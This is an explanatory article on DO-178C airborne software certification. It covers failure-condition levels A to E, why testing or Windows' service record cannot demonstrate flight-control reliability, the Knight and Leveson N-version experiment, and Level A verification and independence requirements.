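# DO-178C and flight-control software: why aircraft use certified real-time operating systems and not Windows

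## How does aviation decide how much proof a piece of software needs?

Aviation authorities use DO-178C to judge whether a company has developed and checked its airborne software carefully enough for the harm a failure could do. Its full title is *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, a standards organisation in Washington, published it in December 2011, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, issued the equivalent text as ED-12C in January 2012. The main authorities that apply it are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

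DO-178C sets out objectives, activities that would meet them, and the evidence that a company must be able to show. It does not list approved programming languages or operating systems. The number of objectives, and so the amount of evidence, rises with how severe the effects of a failure could be, which is judged before anyone writes code. The same scale applies to operating systems, because a program that moves an aeroplane's control surfaces can be no more dependable than the operating system that runs it. A manufacturer who wants to run such a program on Windows, Linux or a small specialist system therefore needs evidence about that system's code too.

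### Flight-control computers and operating systems

In older aeroplanes, cables, rods and hydraulic valves connect the pilot's control column to the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot moves a sensor instead, and a flight-control computer reads it along with other sensors that measure airspeed, attitude and rate of rotation. The computer calculates how far each surface should move, sends commands to the actuators (the hydraulic or electric devices that push the surfaces), and reads back their positions. It repeats this cycle many times a second. Its formulas, called control laws, can also damp an oscillation before the pilot feels it or keep the aircraft from stalling.

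In flight-control software, timing matters as much as arithmetic. A late correction acts on motion that has already changed, so it may make that motion worse.

An operating system shares out a computer's processor time and memory among programs and handles its devices. General-purpose operating systems, such as Windows or ordinary Linux, give good average speed across many uses, and an occasional pause of a fifth of a second does little harm on a desktop computer. A real-time operating system (RTOS) has known upper limits on its response times. A system that always responds within 20 milliseconds qualifies, but one that usually responds within 1 millisecond and has no upper limit does not. If several programs share one computer, the operating system must also keep them from interfering with one another. Some flight-control computers have no commercial operating system, and the manufacturer's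 own code repeatedly runs a fixed list of tasks in a fixed order.

### From the regulation down to the code

No regulation requires the use of DO-178C. The legal requirement is broader and concerns the whole aircraft. For large aeroplanes, it is in section 25.1309 of the US regulations and in EASA's equivalent, CS 25.1309. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an FAA final rule, introduced the current US wording in August 2024.

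Under the requirement, the worse an event is, the less often it may happen. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular that accompanies the section, defines a failure condition as the effect of one or more failures or errors on the aeroplane and the people in or near it. A minor failure condition may be probable, a major one must be remote, and a hazardous one must be extremely remote. A catastrophic one must be extremely improbable, which the FAA puts at about one in a billion per flight hour, and it must not result from any single failure. The FAA first attached numbers to these terms in 1982, as designers gave aircraft more safety-critical functions and the systems grew too complex for the older single-fault check alone.

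Probabilities of this kind suit parts that break. Engineers can count how often pumps of a given design fail and calculate how often two will fail together. Software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the day someone writes it, and it recurs whenever the same circumstances arise. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops something from working as intended, and a development error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. An error may cause failures but does not count as one.

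Engineers can look for errors in a simple device through exhaustive testing and direct inspection. The FAA recognises that exhaustive testing of a system with complex functions may be impossible, because nobody can determine all its states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. It therefore accepts development assurance instead, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. This work should be more rigorous when a malfunction or loss of function could have more severe effects on the aeroplane. The FAA points companies seeking approval to the guidelines ARP4754 for the aircraft and its systems, DO-178 for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

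SAE, an engineering society, publishes ARP4754 and its companion ARP4761, which covers methods of safety assessment. In rough outline, engineers first list what the aircraft has to do, such as climb, slow down on the runway, or show the crew its height. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped, and what would happen if it went wrong without anyone noticing, and they grade the consequences. They then design systems to provide the functions and trace which equipment faults could lead to each graded condition. This analysis determines the design assurance level of each system, and then of each item of hardware and software inside it, so the software team does not choose its own level. *DO-178C demystified*, a briefing by the testing-tool vendor LDRA, explains that DO-178C applies from this point, with a set of objectives for each level.

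SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) is the current edition, and its companion is ARP4761A. FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), the circular that recognises ARP4754 as an acceptable method, still refers to the 2010 edition, ARP4754A. But FAA's 2024 circular on 25.1309 lists the document without a revision letter, and FAA asks readers to use the latest version. European applicants use an equivalent, ED-79B. EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026) announced a clarification notice for ED-79B in June, covering passages that users might misinterpret.

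The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (AC 20-115D, 2017) recognises DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software complies with the regulations. The circular is voluntary, but an applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The applicant must satisfy every objective for the software's level and produce the associated life-cycle data, which includes the plans, requirements, designs, code, test results and records that serve as evidence. The applicant submits a specified part of that data and must provide the rest on request. The FAA still lists the circular as active.

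EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) closely matches the American text but is more explicit about alternatives. An applicant may propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety, but EASA approves it for only one product or article at a time. The applicant therefore has to justify its method as well as its software, and may have to do both again for the next aircraft. The two agencies have looked for a more general approach. According to EASA and FAA's *Abstraction Layer report*, they set up a task force with industry in June 2019 to develop a way to assess other standards and methodologies. In practice, DO-178C remains the main method. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a page from another tool vendor, describes it as the primary document for commercial approvals by the FAA, EASA and Transport Canada, and as the de facto approach in military avionics.

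Both circulars apply to software in type-certificated aircraft, engines and propellers, and in articles built to a technical standard order. A technical standard order is a minimum performance standard for one kind of equipment, such as a radio altimeter antenna. The circulars don't cover software on its own, so an operating system never receives a certificate by itself. The authority approves an aircraft or a piece of equipment that contains it, for the use the applicant described. When a supplier advertises an operating system as "DO-178C certified", the phrase is best understood to mean that the supplier can provide evidence for an applicant to use in its own approval.

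### Levels A to E

DO-178C has five software levels, each tied to the worst failure condition the software could cause or contribute to. In the table below, the effects follow the FAA and the counts come from Rapita Systems.

| Software level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 71 | 33 |
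| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too stretched to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload; possible injuries | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of margin or rise in workload; some discomfort in the cabin | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | 0 | 0 |

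Independence means that someone other than the author, or a suitable tool, does the checking. The counts in that column are less certain than the totals. Other tables give 30, 18, 5 and 2, which is three fewer at every level, so the column is only a guide to proportion. The totals of 66, 65, 57 and 28 in older articles come from the previous edition, DO-178B.

Moving from Level D to Level C raises the number of objectives from 26 to 62, while moving from C to A adds only nine. Verification at Level D is largely external, based on testing the software against its requirements, and the FAA does not count the design description or the source code as part of the approved type design. From Level C upwards, developers must also provide evidence about the code itself, including that tests have executed every statement. Between C and A, the changes are mostly in who does the checking and how thorough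 it is. On Rapita Systems' figures, the number of objectives that must be checked independently quadruples, and the tests must satisfy a stricter coverage measure known as MC/DC.

Vendors' tables often list a failure rate for each level, such as one in a billion hours for Level A. These rates apply to failure conditions of the aircraft's systems, not to the software itself, and meeting all 71 objectives does not demonstrate that a program will fail less than once in a billion hours. The level determines how much work the developers do and how much of it someone else checks. The belief that this work leads to a low accident rate is an engineering judgement.

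### Three functions and their levels

A fly-by-wire airliner has software at both ends of the scale. The grades below are illustrations based on the FAA's definitions. On a real project, the applicant proposes the grades and needs the authority to accept the assessment behind them.

If the elevators, which control an aircraft's pitch, stop responding or swing to full travel on their own, the crew may be unable to continue safe flight and landing. The FAA classes such a condition as catastrophic unless more specific guidance defines it differently. No single failure is allowed to cause it, so the manufacturer installs several computers and separates their power supplies and wiring. Software that could cause it is assigned Level A, and so is the operating system that software runs on, because failing to run the control program on time stops the commands to the elevators, as a mistake in the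 control law can.

Suppose the main screen showing the aircraft's attitude goes blank, but a standby instrument with its own sensor and power supply still works. The crew can still fly, with a smaller safety margin and more work. If the reduction is significant but not large, the failure condition is major, and the software that could blank the screen needs Level C.

Now suppose the screen stays lit but shows the wings level while the aircraft rolls. At night or in cloud, the pilots may believe it. The standby instrument helps only if somebody notices that the two disagree, and the result could be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA's definition of a failure includes malfunction as well as loss, and assessors must consider the phase of flight and adverse conditions when they grade one. They must therefore assess a false display as well as a blank one, and the worse case sets the software level.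 The same display software moves up to level B or A, unless something else in the design catches the false reading.

Losing **cabin entertainment** annoys passengers but does not affect safety. Section 25.1309(a)(2) covers such equipment, and the FAA does not require the applicant to show that it works properly, only that it cannot harm anything else, for instance by starting a fire, exposing passengers to high voltage or interfering with a system that affects safety. If the equipment is obviously isolated, a fairly simple evaluation of the installation is enough. If the isolation depends on complex means, the FAA may expect a more formal analysis or a design change. The software is Level E, for which DO-178C sets no objectives, so its maker may use any operating system. EASA is reviewing this category in *Regular update of CS-25* (2026), a consultation on the rules for large aeroplanes that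 includes an item on (a)(2) equipment and another on safety assessment standards.

### How a design can lower a level

Extra computers do not lower a software level by themselves. Take two channels whose hardware fails independently, each with a probability of one in 100,000 in any hour. The chance that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in ten billion. If both channels run the same program, however, a mistake in it can strike both at the same moment, and the multiplication no longer holds. FAA's definition of a single failure deals with the same problem: any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent counts as one.

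ARP4754 allows an item to be developed to a lower level when a catastrophic condition can arise only if two independent items both go wrong. The applicant may then develop one item to Level A and the other to no lower than Level C, or both to Level B. Proving independence is difficult because two teams that write different code from the same faulty requirement will produce two programs with the same fault. The applicant therefore has to show differences in requirements and design as well as in code.

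Another approach, monitoring, limits the effect of an error. Suppose one computer calculates the elevator command, and a second, with separately developed software, checks the command and disconnects the first computer if the result looks wrong. An error that could otherwise drive the elevator to full travel then causes only the loss of one channel, which the remaining channels can cover. DO-178C permits the monitored software to drop to the level that fits the loss of its function, but the monitor must meet the level of the original hazard, and no single fault may disable both the function and its monitor. The strict requirement therefore moves to a smaller and simpler program, which the applicant can check more thoroughly.

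A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing, and the aircraft may then fly for weeks without that protection. Section 25.1309 requires applicants to eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical. These are hidden failures that could combine with another failure or event to cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Another paragraph covers catastrophic conditions that result from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight.

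These techniques make less difference to the choice of operating system than one might expect. Lowering a computer from Level A to Level B removes two of the 71 objectives and a good part of the independent checking. Lowering it from Level A to Level C removes nine objectives, leaving 62. The burden on the operating system falls steeply only at Level D, but few developers can argue that the software steering the aircraft could cause nothing worse than a minor failure condition.

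### From DO-178 to DO-178C, and what comes next

The first DO-178 appeared in 1982 and sorted software into critical, essential and non-essential. DO-178A replaced these categories with three numbered levels, and DO-178B introduced lettered levels in 1992. In December 2004 RTCA and EUROCAE approved a joint committee to update DO-178B. According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), the committee judged that DO-178B had struck the right balance between effort and confidence, so it set out to revise the text "without raising the bar". DO-178C followed seven years later, together with a document on software tools (DO-330) and three supplements: DO-331 on model-based development, DO-332 on object-oriented programming and DO-333 on formal methods, which use mathematical proof. The supplements add to or modify the main document's objectives, and an applicant cannot use them alone.

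Older editions of DO-178 are still used. The FAA's AC 20-115D includes a table for converting the levels of software that the agency approved under them. Software developed to Level 2 of DO-178A, for example, can count as Level B, C or D, but not A. A company may even develop new software for a new aircraft using its processes for DO-178B, which dates from 1992. Among other conditions, the company must have used those processes before on a certified product at the same level or higher, the processes must have no known deficiencies, and the company may not claim that the software satisfies DO-178C.

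In 2026 there was no sign of a rewrite of DO-178C itself, but changes to related documents had been proposed. A joint committee, RTCA SC-240/EUROCAE WG-117, maintains the whole family of documents, and EUROCAE's *Report on plans for deliverables and future work* (2025) lists those the committee proposes to update. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) records requested changes to DO-330, DO-331 and DO-248C, a volume of supporting information, but does not list DO-178C among them. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026), from that March, records only a new FAA representative for SC-240.

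The new document most relevant to operating systems is DO-395, a supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024) split it into two releases, the first for Levels C and D and the second, due in June 2027, for Levels A and B. FAA (2025) described a new edition of its software circular, AC 20-115E, as a potential revision in connection with DO-395. FAA (2026) again listed the circular with the supplement, but no longer called the revision potential.

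It is unclear how much weight regulators will give the second release. At the December 2025 meeting, a committee member from Garmin, an avionics maker, asked whether off-the-shelf software could achieve a high level of criticality. According to RTCA records, the FAA and EASA representatives each answered that they needed more information and that experts were reviewing the question. When pressed later about Levels A and B, the FAA representative said the agency wanted to see the finished document, and how industry used it, before deciding.

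## Why can't testing or years of use replace this process?

DO-178C requires evidence about how developers wrote and checked a program because nobody can run a test long enough to show that flight-control software fails as rarely as it must. For the same reason, Windows's long record in offices and homes is only limited evidence that it is reliable enough for flight control.

The target for a catastrophic failure condition is about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies roughly 100 million hours. At that rate, the chance that the condition occurs at least once in the fleet's lifetime is about 0.1. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gave a similar example and thought the target reasonable, since an airliner has many safety-critical systems.

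Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software can have a failure rate in use even though it doesn't wear out. A flight-control program runs ten or more times a second, each time with new sensor readings. If a few rare combinations of readings trigger a mistake in the code, failures come at unpredictable times, much as they do with a part that breaks.

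That rate is hard to measure. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), a study for the FAA, quotes the passage of DO-178B that explains why the document sets no error rates for software. The committee had examined methods for estimating the errors left after verification and did not trust any of them enough. DO-178C likewise has no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the rate at which testers find defects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* includes the explanation that "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

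### How long would a test have to run?

Suppose engineers run the finished program under realistic conditions and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p per hour, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−pt). To have confidence C that the rate is below p, the engineers must continue until a program with exactly that rate would have had only a 1 − C chance of lasting so long:

e^(−pt) = 1 − C, so t = −ln(1 − C) / p.

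For 99% confidence, the test must last about 4.6 times (−ln(0.01)) as long as the average interval between failures that the engineers want to rule out.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one computer | On 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 6 months | 5 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,250 years | 5 years |
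| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

Testing can support a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours, if the budget is generous. Testing for one in a billion is impractical on real equipment, since even 50% confidence would take 79,000 years on one computer. The times in the table also apply only if the program never fails during the test. If it fails and engineers repair it, the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

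Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure was 1.14 million years with one copy being tested, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought such systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten at once.

Testing faster than real time works for a slow system. If a program receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 16 days. But a flight-control system receives at least ten inputs a second, and its program may use most of the computer's capacity, so there is little idle time to cut.

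Cheap computing has weakened the argument that this much testing would cost too much. A million simulated copies would complete 4.6 billion hours in about six months. But the result would apply to real aircraft only if the test inputs were statistically representative of operational use, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. For this target, the simulation would have to include combinations of weather, equipment faults and pilot actions that occur once in hundreds of millions of hours, and reproduce them about as often as they really happen. Engineers have few or no observations from which to estimate those frequencies. They would also need a trustworthy way to decide whether each output was correct.

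Another shortcut would be to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In the first, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as the programmers removed six bugs. The fitted curve implied that they would have to remove 23 to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the estimated time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

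These times are so long because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent errors first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### Would several versions of the program help?

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours, though each version alone is far less reliable. Butler and Finelli worked through this example and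 showed that the result depends entirely on independence. Without that assumption, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped clear of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those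 of a 28th program, which had already been through several million.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was correct in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Their test statistic was 100.51, far above the threshold of 2.33, so chance isn't a plausible explanation.

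About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The programmers had not copied from one another, and programs shared failures across the two universities as well as within each. They probably shared faults because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

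Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result, which came from a single problem. The programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. The experiment does not show that extra versions are useless, and Littlewood and Strigini report that diversity improved reliability in several experiments, though by much less than if the versions failed independently.

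A better result from more experienced programmers would not settle the question for flight controls, because joint failures at the required failure rate are too rare to observe. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions failed independently, they would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

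Designers can still use a second version to detect errors. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. The aircraft could then continue and land safely using backup procedures. This design doesn't catch a mistake that both programs share. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper to produce, and that people have begun to experiment with them. Cost was an old objection to the method, but lowering it doesn't make the versions' errors independent.

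### What can Windows claim from its record?

A billion computers running the same version of Windows would accumulate 4.6 billion hours of use in less than five hours. No avionics supplier could match that experience. DO-178C does allow an applicant to offer service history as an alternative way of meeting some objectives. Under DO-178B, which first set out the method, a service history is a continuous period of use in a known environment, with failures recorded. *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), a study for the FAA, explains that DO-178C gives no numerical criteria for accepting such a record. The applicant and the authority agree on the criteria case by case.

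The applicant first has to show that the service record belongs to the version that will fly. Microsoft updates Windows regularly, and some users install an update while others do not. Ferrell and Ferrell advise against counting all these users' hours together. The applicant must divide the hours by version and count only those from versions clearly similar to the intended one. DO-178B left open whether the count should restart after a major change.

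The environment must be similar too, including the processor, the connected devices, and the demands on memory and time. A program can depend on its surroundings in ways that nobody notices, as happened with the Patriot missile system. Its designers expected it to run for hours at a time against aircraft, but operators at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had kept it running for days to defend against missiles. The error in its clock grew the longer it ran, and the system failed to intercept an incoming Scud.

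An applicant also needs to know about the failures, but Ferrell and Ferrell list several reasons why a vendor's count may be too low: some users never report a problem, others work around it and stop reporting it, and the vendor may record faults found by its staff differently from those found by customers. Desktop users also have no reason to notice many of the failures that matter for flight control. If Windows responds 50 milliseconds late to a mouse click, nobody files a report, but the same delay could matter to a program that has to move an aircraft's elevator.

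The last condition is that only use similar to the proposed use counts. Ferrell and Ferrell write that of 10,000 copies in service, perhaps only ten are doing similar work. They illustrate the danger with Ariane 5, a European rocket that reused alignment software that had flown on Ariane 4 under different conditions. One function ran for longer than the new launch sequence required and produced an error during flight. As a result, both processors stopped producing correct output, and the rocket swung more than 20 degrees out of line with the airflow and destroyed itself.

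Even a record that meets all these conditions covers only part of DO-178C. Ferrell and Ferrell divide the 66 objectives of DO-178B into six areas and find that service history is relevant to two of them, verification and the control of versions and problem reports. Verification accounts for about 60% of the objectives, so credit for service history could be useful. But years of use provide no evidence about how the original developers planned the work. Error-handling code is also the least likely to have run.

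In practice, applicants have gained little from using service history. A companion volume, Ferrell and Ferrell's *Software Service History Report* (2002), describes its use as "extremely problematic". An RTCA subgroup on ground systems tried to set minimum periods of use for each level but could not agree. Krodel's *Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Avionics Software Study* (2001), also for the FAA, concluded that typical off-the-shelf components suit Levels C and D better than A and B. Fifteen years later, Mutuel and colleagues wrote a series of questions to decide whether a record is suitable, and most sequences of answers led to rejection. They thought a restricted case was possible at Level D. They also proposed another method, with a minimum period of use for every level, but it would require changes to the existing guidance.

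### How much can operating experience add?

A defender of operating experience can object that 4.6 billion hours is what engineers would need if they knew nothing else about the program. In Bayesian statistics, an observer starts with a degree of belief based on other evidence and revises it as the hours accumulate. Littlewood and Strigini examined this approach and preferred it to the classical one, but it doesn't close the gap. For an observer with almost no prior information, t₀ hours without a failure give a probability of

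t₀ / (t₀ + t)

that the program will run for another t hours. The chance of lasting another t₀ hours is therefore one half. A fleet with 30 million failure-free hours has an even chance of another 30 million, which is valuable evidence but falls short of a billion by a factor of more than 30.

Stronger prior belief in a program's reliability helps, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer sees a program run for a thousand hours without failure and wants even odds that it will run for a million. To reach that conclusion, the observer had to believe the odds were almost even before seeing the program run.

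The reply is more persuasive when it concerns the chance that a program has no dangerous fault at all. If the development evidence justifies 90% confidence that it has none, the fleet has at least a 90% chance of completing its whole life without a failure, however many hours it flies. This matches the 0.1 risk that the one-in-a-billion target allows. Flight experience can then reduce the remaining 10% doubt. If the only alternative is a fault that appears once in a million hours, 3 million failure-free hours reduce the doubt to about 0.6%. If the fault appears once in 100 million hours, the same experience reduces it only to 9.7%. Early flights can therefore expose the more frequent faults, but they provide little information about the rare ones.

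Probably the best statistical argument for judging software by how people developed it depends on a level of confidence in the development method, such as 90%, that someone has to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who starts from ignorance and sees a method succeed in all of n projects should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But the projects would have to be alike, and success here means that the program reached the required reliability, which nobody can confirm without an enormous amount of use. They concluded that a good process supports only modest numerical claims, and that the guidelines for airliner software fall far short of the assurance needed. British nuclear guidelines of the time limited such claims. Designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less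 than once in 10,000 demands, so any further protection had to come from elsewhere in the plant.

The argument depends on already having reason to believe that the software is free of dangerous faults. An applicant without Microsoft's development evidence has little reason to believe this about Windows, and the regular fixes are a reason to believe that it does contain such faults.

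## What must be reviewed at Level A, and by whom?

At Level A, engineers have to record every step between a requirement for the aircraft and the program that runs on it, and someone has to check each step. Of the 71 objectives, 43 concern verification, according to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*. Some of this work is testing, but most of the 43 objectives call for reviews or analyses. In a review, a qualified person reads an item against a checklist. An analysis produces repeatable evidence, such as a calculation of the longest time a function can take. Reviews and analyses can start before there is any code to run.

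### One requirement, from the aircraft to the test bench

Suppose that large elevator movements at high speed could overload an aeroplane's tail. The systems engineers write a requirement that above 300 knots, the flight-control system shall command no more than 10 degrees of elevator (the figures are invented). They develop and check this requirement under ARP4754, before DO-178C applies. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C for the FAA and noted that it relies heavily on such requirements being right. If the tail can bear only 8 degrees, a software team can satisfy every DO-178C objective and still deliver a program that commands 10.

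The software team then writes high-level requirements, which state how the software should behave at its boundaries with the rest of the system, as a verification specialist explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. A first draft might read, "When airspeed is above 300 knots, the software shall keep the elevator command between −10 and +10 degrees." The table shows what reviewers must establish about this requirement, and the lowest software level at which Holloway and Graydon found each check.

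| What reviewers must establish | Questions about this requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the system requirement | Does the limit hold in every flight mode? | Level D |
| Accuracy and consistency | Is this indicated or true airspeed? Does another requirement allow 15 degrees? | Level D |
| Traceability | Does a link lead back to the system requirement? | Level D |
| Verifiability | How soon must the limit take effect? A tester can check "within 20 milliseconds" but not "promptly". | Level C |
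| Conformance to standards | Does it have a unique identifier and units, as the company's rules require? | Level C |
| Accuracy of algorithms | What happens as the speed passes 300 knots? | Level C |
| Compatibility with the target computer | Can the computer read the airspeed and respond in time? | Level B |

In this case, the check on algorithms exposes a problem. Suppose the software allows 25 degrees below 300 knots. If the pilot pulls hard while the speed wavers around 300, the limit jumps between 25 and 10 degrees, and the elevator may jump with it. The engineers solve this by lowering the limit gradually, from 25 degrees at 280 knots to 10 degrees at 300. The system requirement doesn't cover speeds below 300 knots, so the gradual reduction is a derived requirement, which adds behaviour beyond what the system requirement specifies. The team must send it to the people who assess the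 aircraft's safety. It takes some control away from the pilot at 290 knots, and software engineers can't judge whether that is safe.

Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. Between 280 and 300 knots, one of them would be

limit = 25 − 0.75 × (airspeed − 280),

which gives 17.5 degrees at 290 knots. Engineers also design the software architecture, which divides the program into components and settles how data and control pass between them. Here, the component that reads the airspeed has to run before the one that calculates the limit, or the calculation will use an old value. Reviewers ask much the same questions about the low-level requirements as about the high-level ones. They also check that the components fit together and, if several programs share the computer, that the partitioning between them holds.

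Reviewers compare the code with the low-level requirements and the architecture, check it against the coding standard, and confirm that it traces back to a requirement. They also look for faults such as a number too large for its variable, a variable that the program reads before setting, or a function that could run for too long. Mathematical proof can replace some of this reading. In *DO 333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller applied three kinds of formal method to a two-channel flight guidance system to illustrate the evidence that proofs can supply for DO-178C.

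Next, engineers compile and link the code into the executable that runs on the flight computer. They check the linker's output for missing components and overlapping memory addresses. Testers then check the executable against the requirements. For example, a command of 20 degrees should come out as 17.5 at 290 knots and as 10 at 310 knots. Robustness tests use abnormal inputs, such as a negative airspeed or a sensor that stops sending data. A reviewer checks the test procedures and results, and confirms that every requirement has tests. Engineers then measure how much of the code the tests exercised, using MC/DC as the criterion at Level A.

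Each step adds a record to the life-cycle data, including review results, and trace data link these records in both directions. An auditor can follow the links down from the 10-degree limit to confirm that somebody coded and tested it, or up from a line of code to find out why it is there. If code has no requirement above it, the team must remove it or explain it. This rule covers everything in the executable, including any operating system.

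### Independence in practice

DO-178C requires independence for some of these checks, which means that a different person must do them, though that person may work for the same company. In low-level testing, for example, the person who writes the test cases must not be the one who wrote the code. Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999) surveyed 300 people in the American industry for NASA and the FAA in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*, and 86% of those who answered the question on independence understood it this way.

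Holloway and Graydon identify 13 verification objectives that require independence at Level B. Level A adds 12 more, mostly about the architecture and the tests.

| Item | Independent at Levels A and B | Independent at Level A only |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Compliance; accuracy and consistency; algorithms | None |
| Low-level requirements | Compliance; accuracy and consistency; algorithms | None |
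| Architecture | None | Compatibility with high-level requirements; consistency; partitioning |
| Source code | Compliance with low-level requirements | Compliance with architecture; accuracy and consistency |
| Files of settings | Correctness and completeness; verification | None |
| Executable | Compliance with low-level requirements | Robustness against low-level requirements |
| Testing | Statement, decision and coupling coverage | Test procedures; test results; coverage of high-level and of low-level requirements; MC/DC; object code that does not trace to source |

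Even at Level A, authors may do the other 18 checks themselves, including those for traceability and conformance to standards. At Levels C and D, no verification objective requires independence, so a programmer at Level C may review their own code. Quality assurance must be independent at all four levels, with five objectives at Levels A to C and two at Level D. Adding these to the verification objectives that require independence gives the lower of the two sets of counts in circulation.

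A second reader is useful because authors tend to see what they meant to write. But reviewers probably share some blind spots with authors, just as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared some with one another. Even so, 82% of the practitioners surveyed by Hayhurst and colleagues called independence extremely or somewhat valuable, and 58.5% said their company would spend as much or almost as much on it if DO-178B did not require it.

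Independence also affects staffing. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes a company that has spent two decades developing Level A software for flight-control computers. It typically has five to ten developers. Another five to ten people engineer the requirements, and five to ten more build simulators and test environments. Testing, quality assurance, configuration management and liaison with the certification authority each take three to five specialists. About one in five of these people writes the flight software.

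### Plans, quality assurance and the authority's reviews

Before development starts, the applicant writes five plans. The main one, the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, describes the software and how the applicant will meet the objectives. Rapita Systems calls it "essentially a compliance contract" with the authority. The other four cover development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. From Level C upwards, the applicant also sets its own standards for requirements, design and code, which reviewers check the work against. The applicant submits the main plan, then submits an index of everything in the finished version and a summary of the work at the end.

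Quality assurance staff check whether the team followed its plans, not whether 10 degrees is the right limit. They attend some of the reviews, watch tests and builds, and audit records. They typically find problems such as a change to the code without a matching change to the requirements, or two groups using different versions of a tool. They must have the authority to get problems corrected, so Rapita Systems advises against having them report to engineering managers. At the end, they hold a conformity review to confirm that the records are complete and that the team can build and load the software from its written instructions.

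The authority usually examines a project at four points, called stages of involvement. The first review covers the plans and standards, and is usually done at a desk. The second covers requirements, design and code, and the third covers verification. At either of these, an auditor might pick the elevator limit and ask to see every link from the system requirement to the test result. The fourth review normally follows the conformity review and checks that the evidence is complete and correct, according to Rapita Systems' *SOI #4*.

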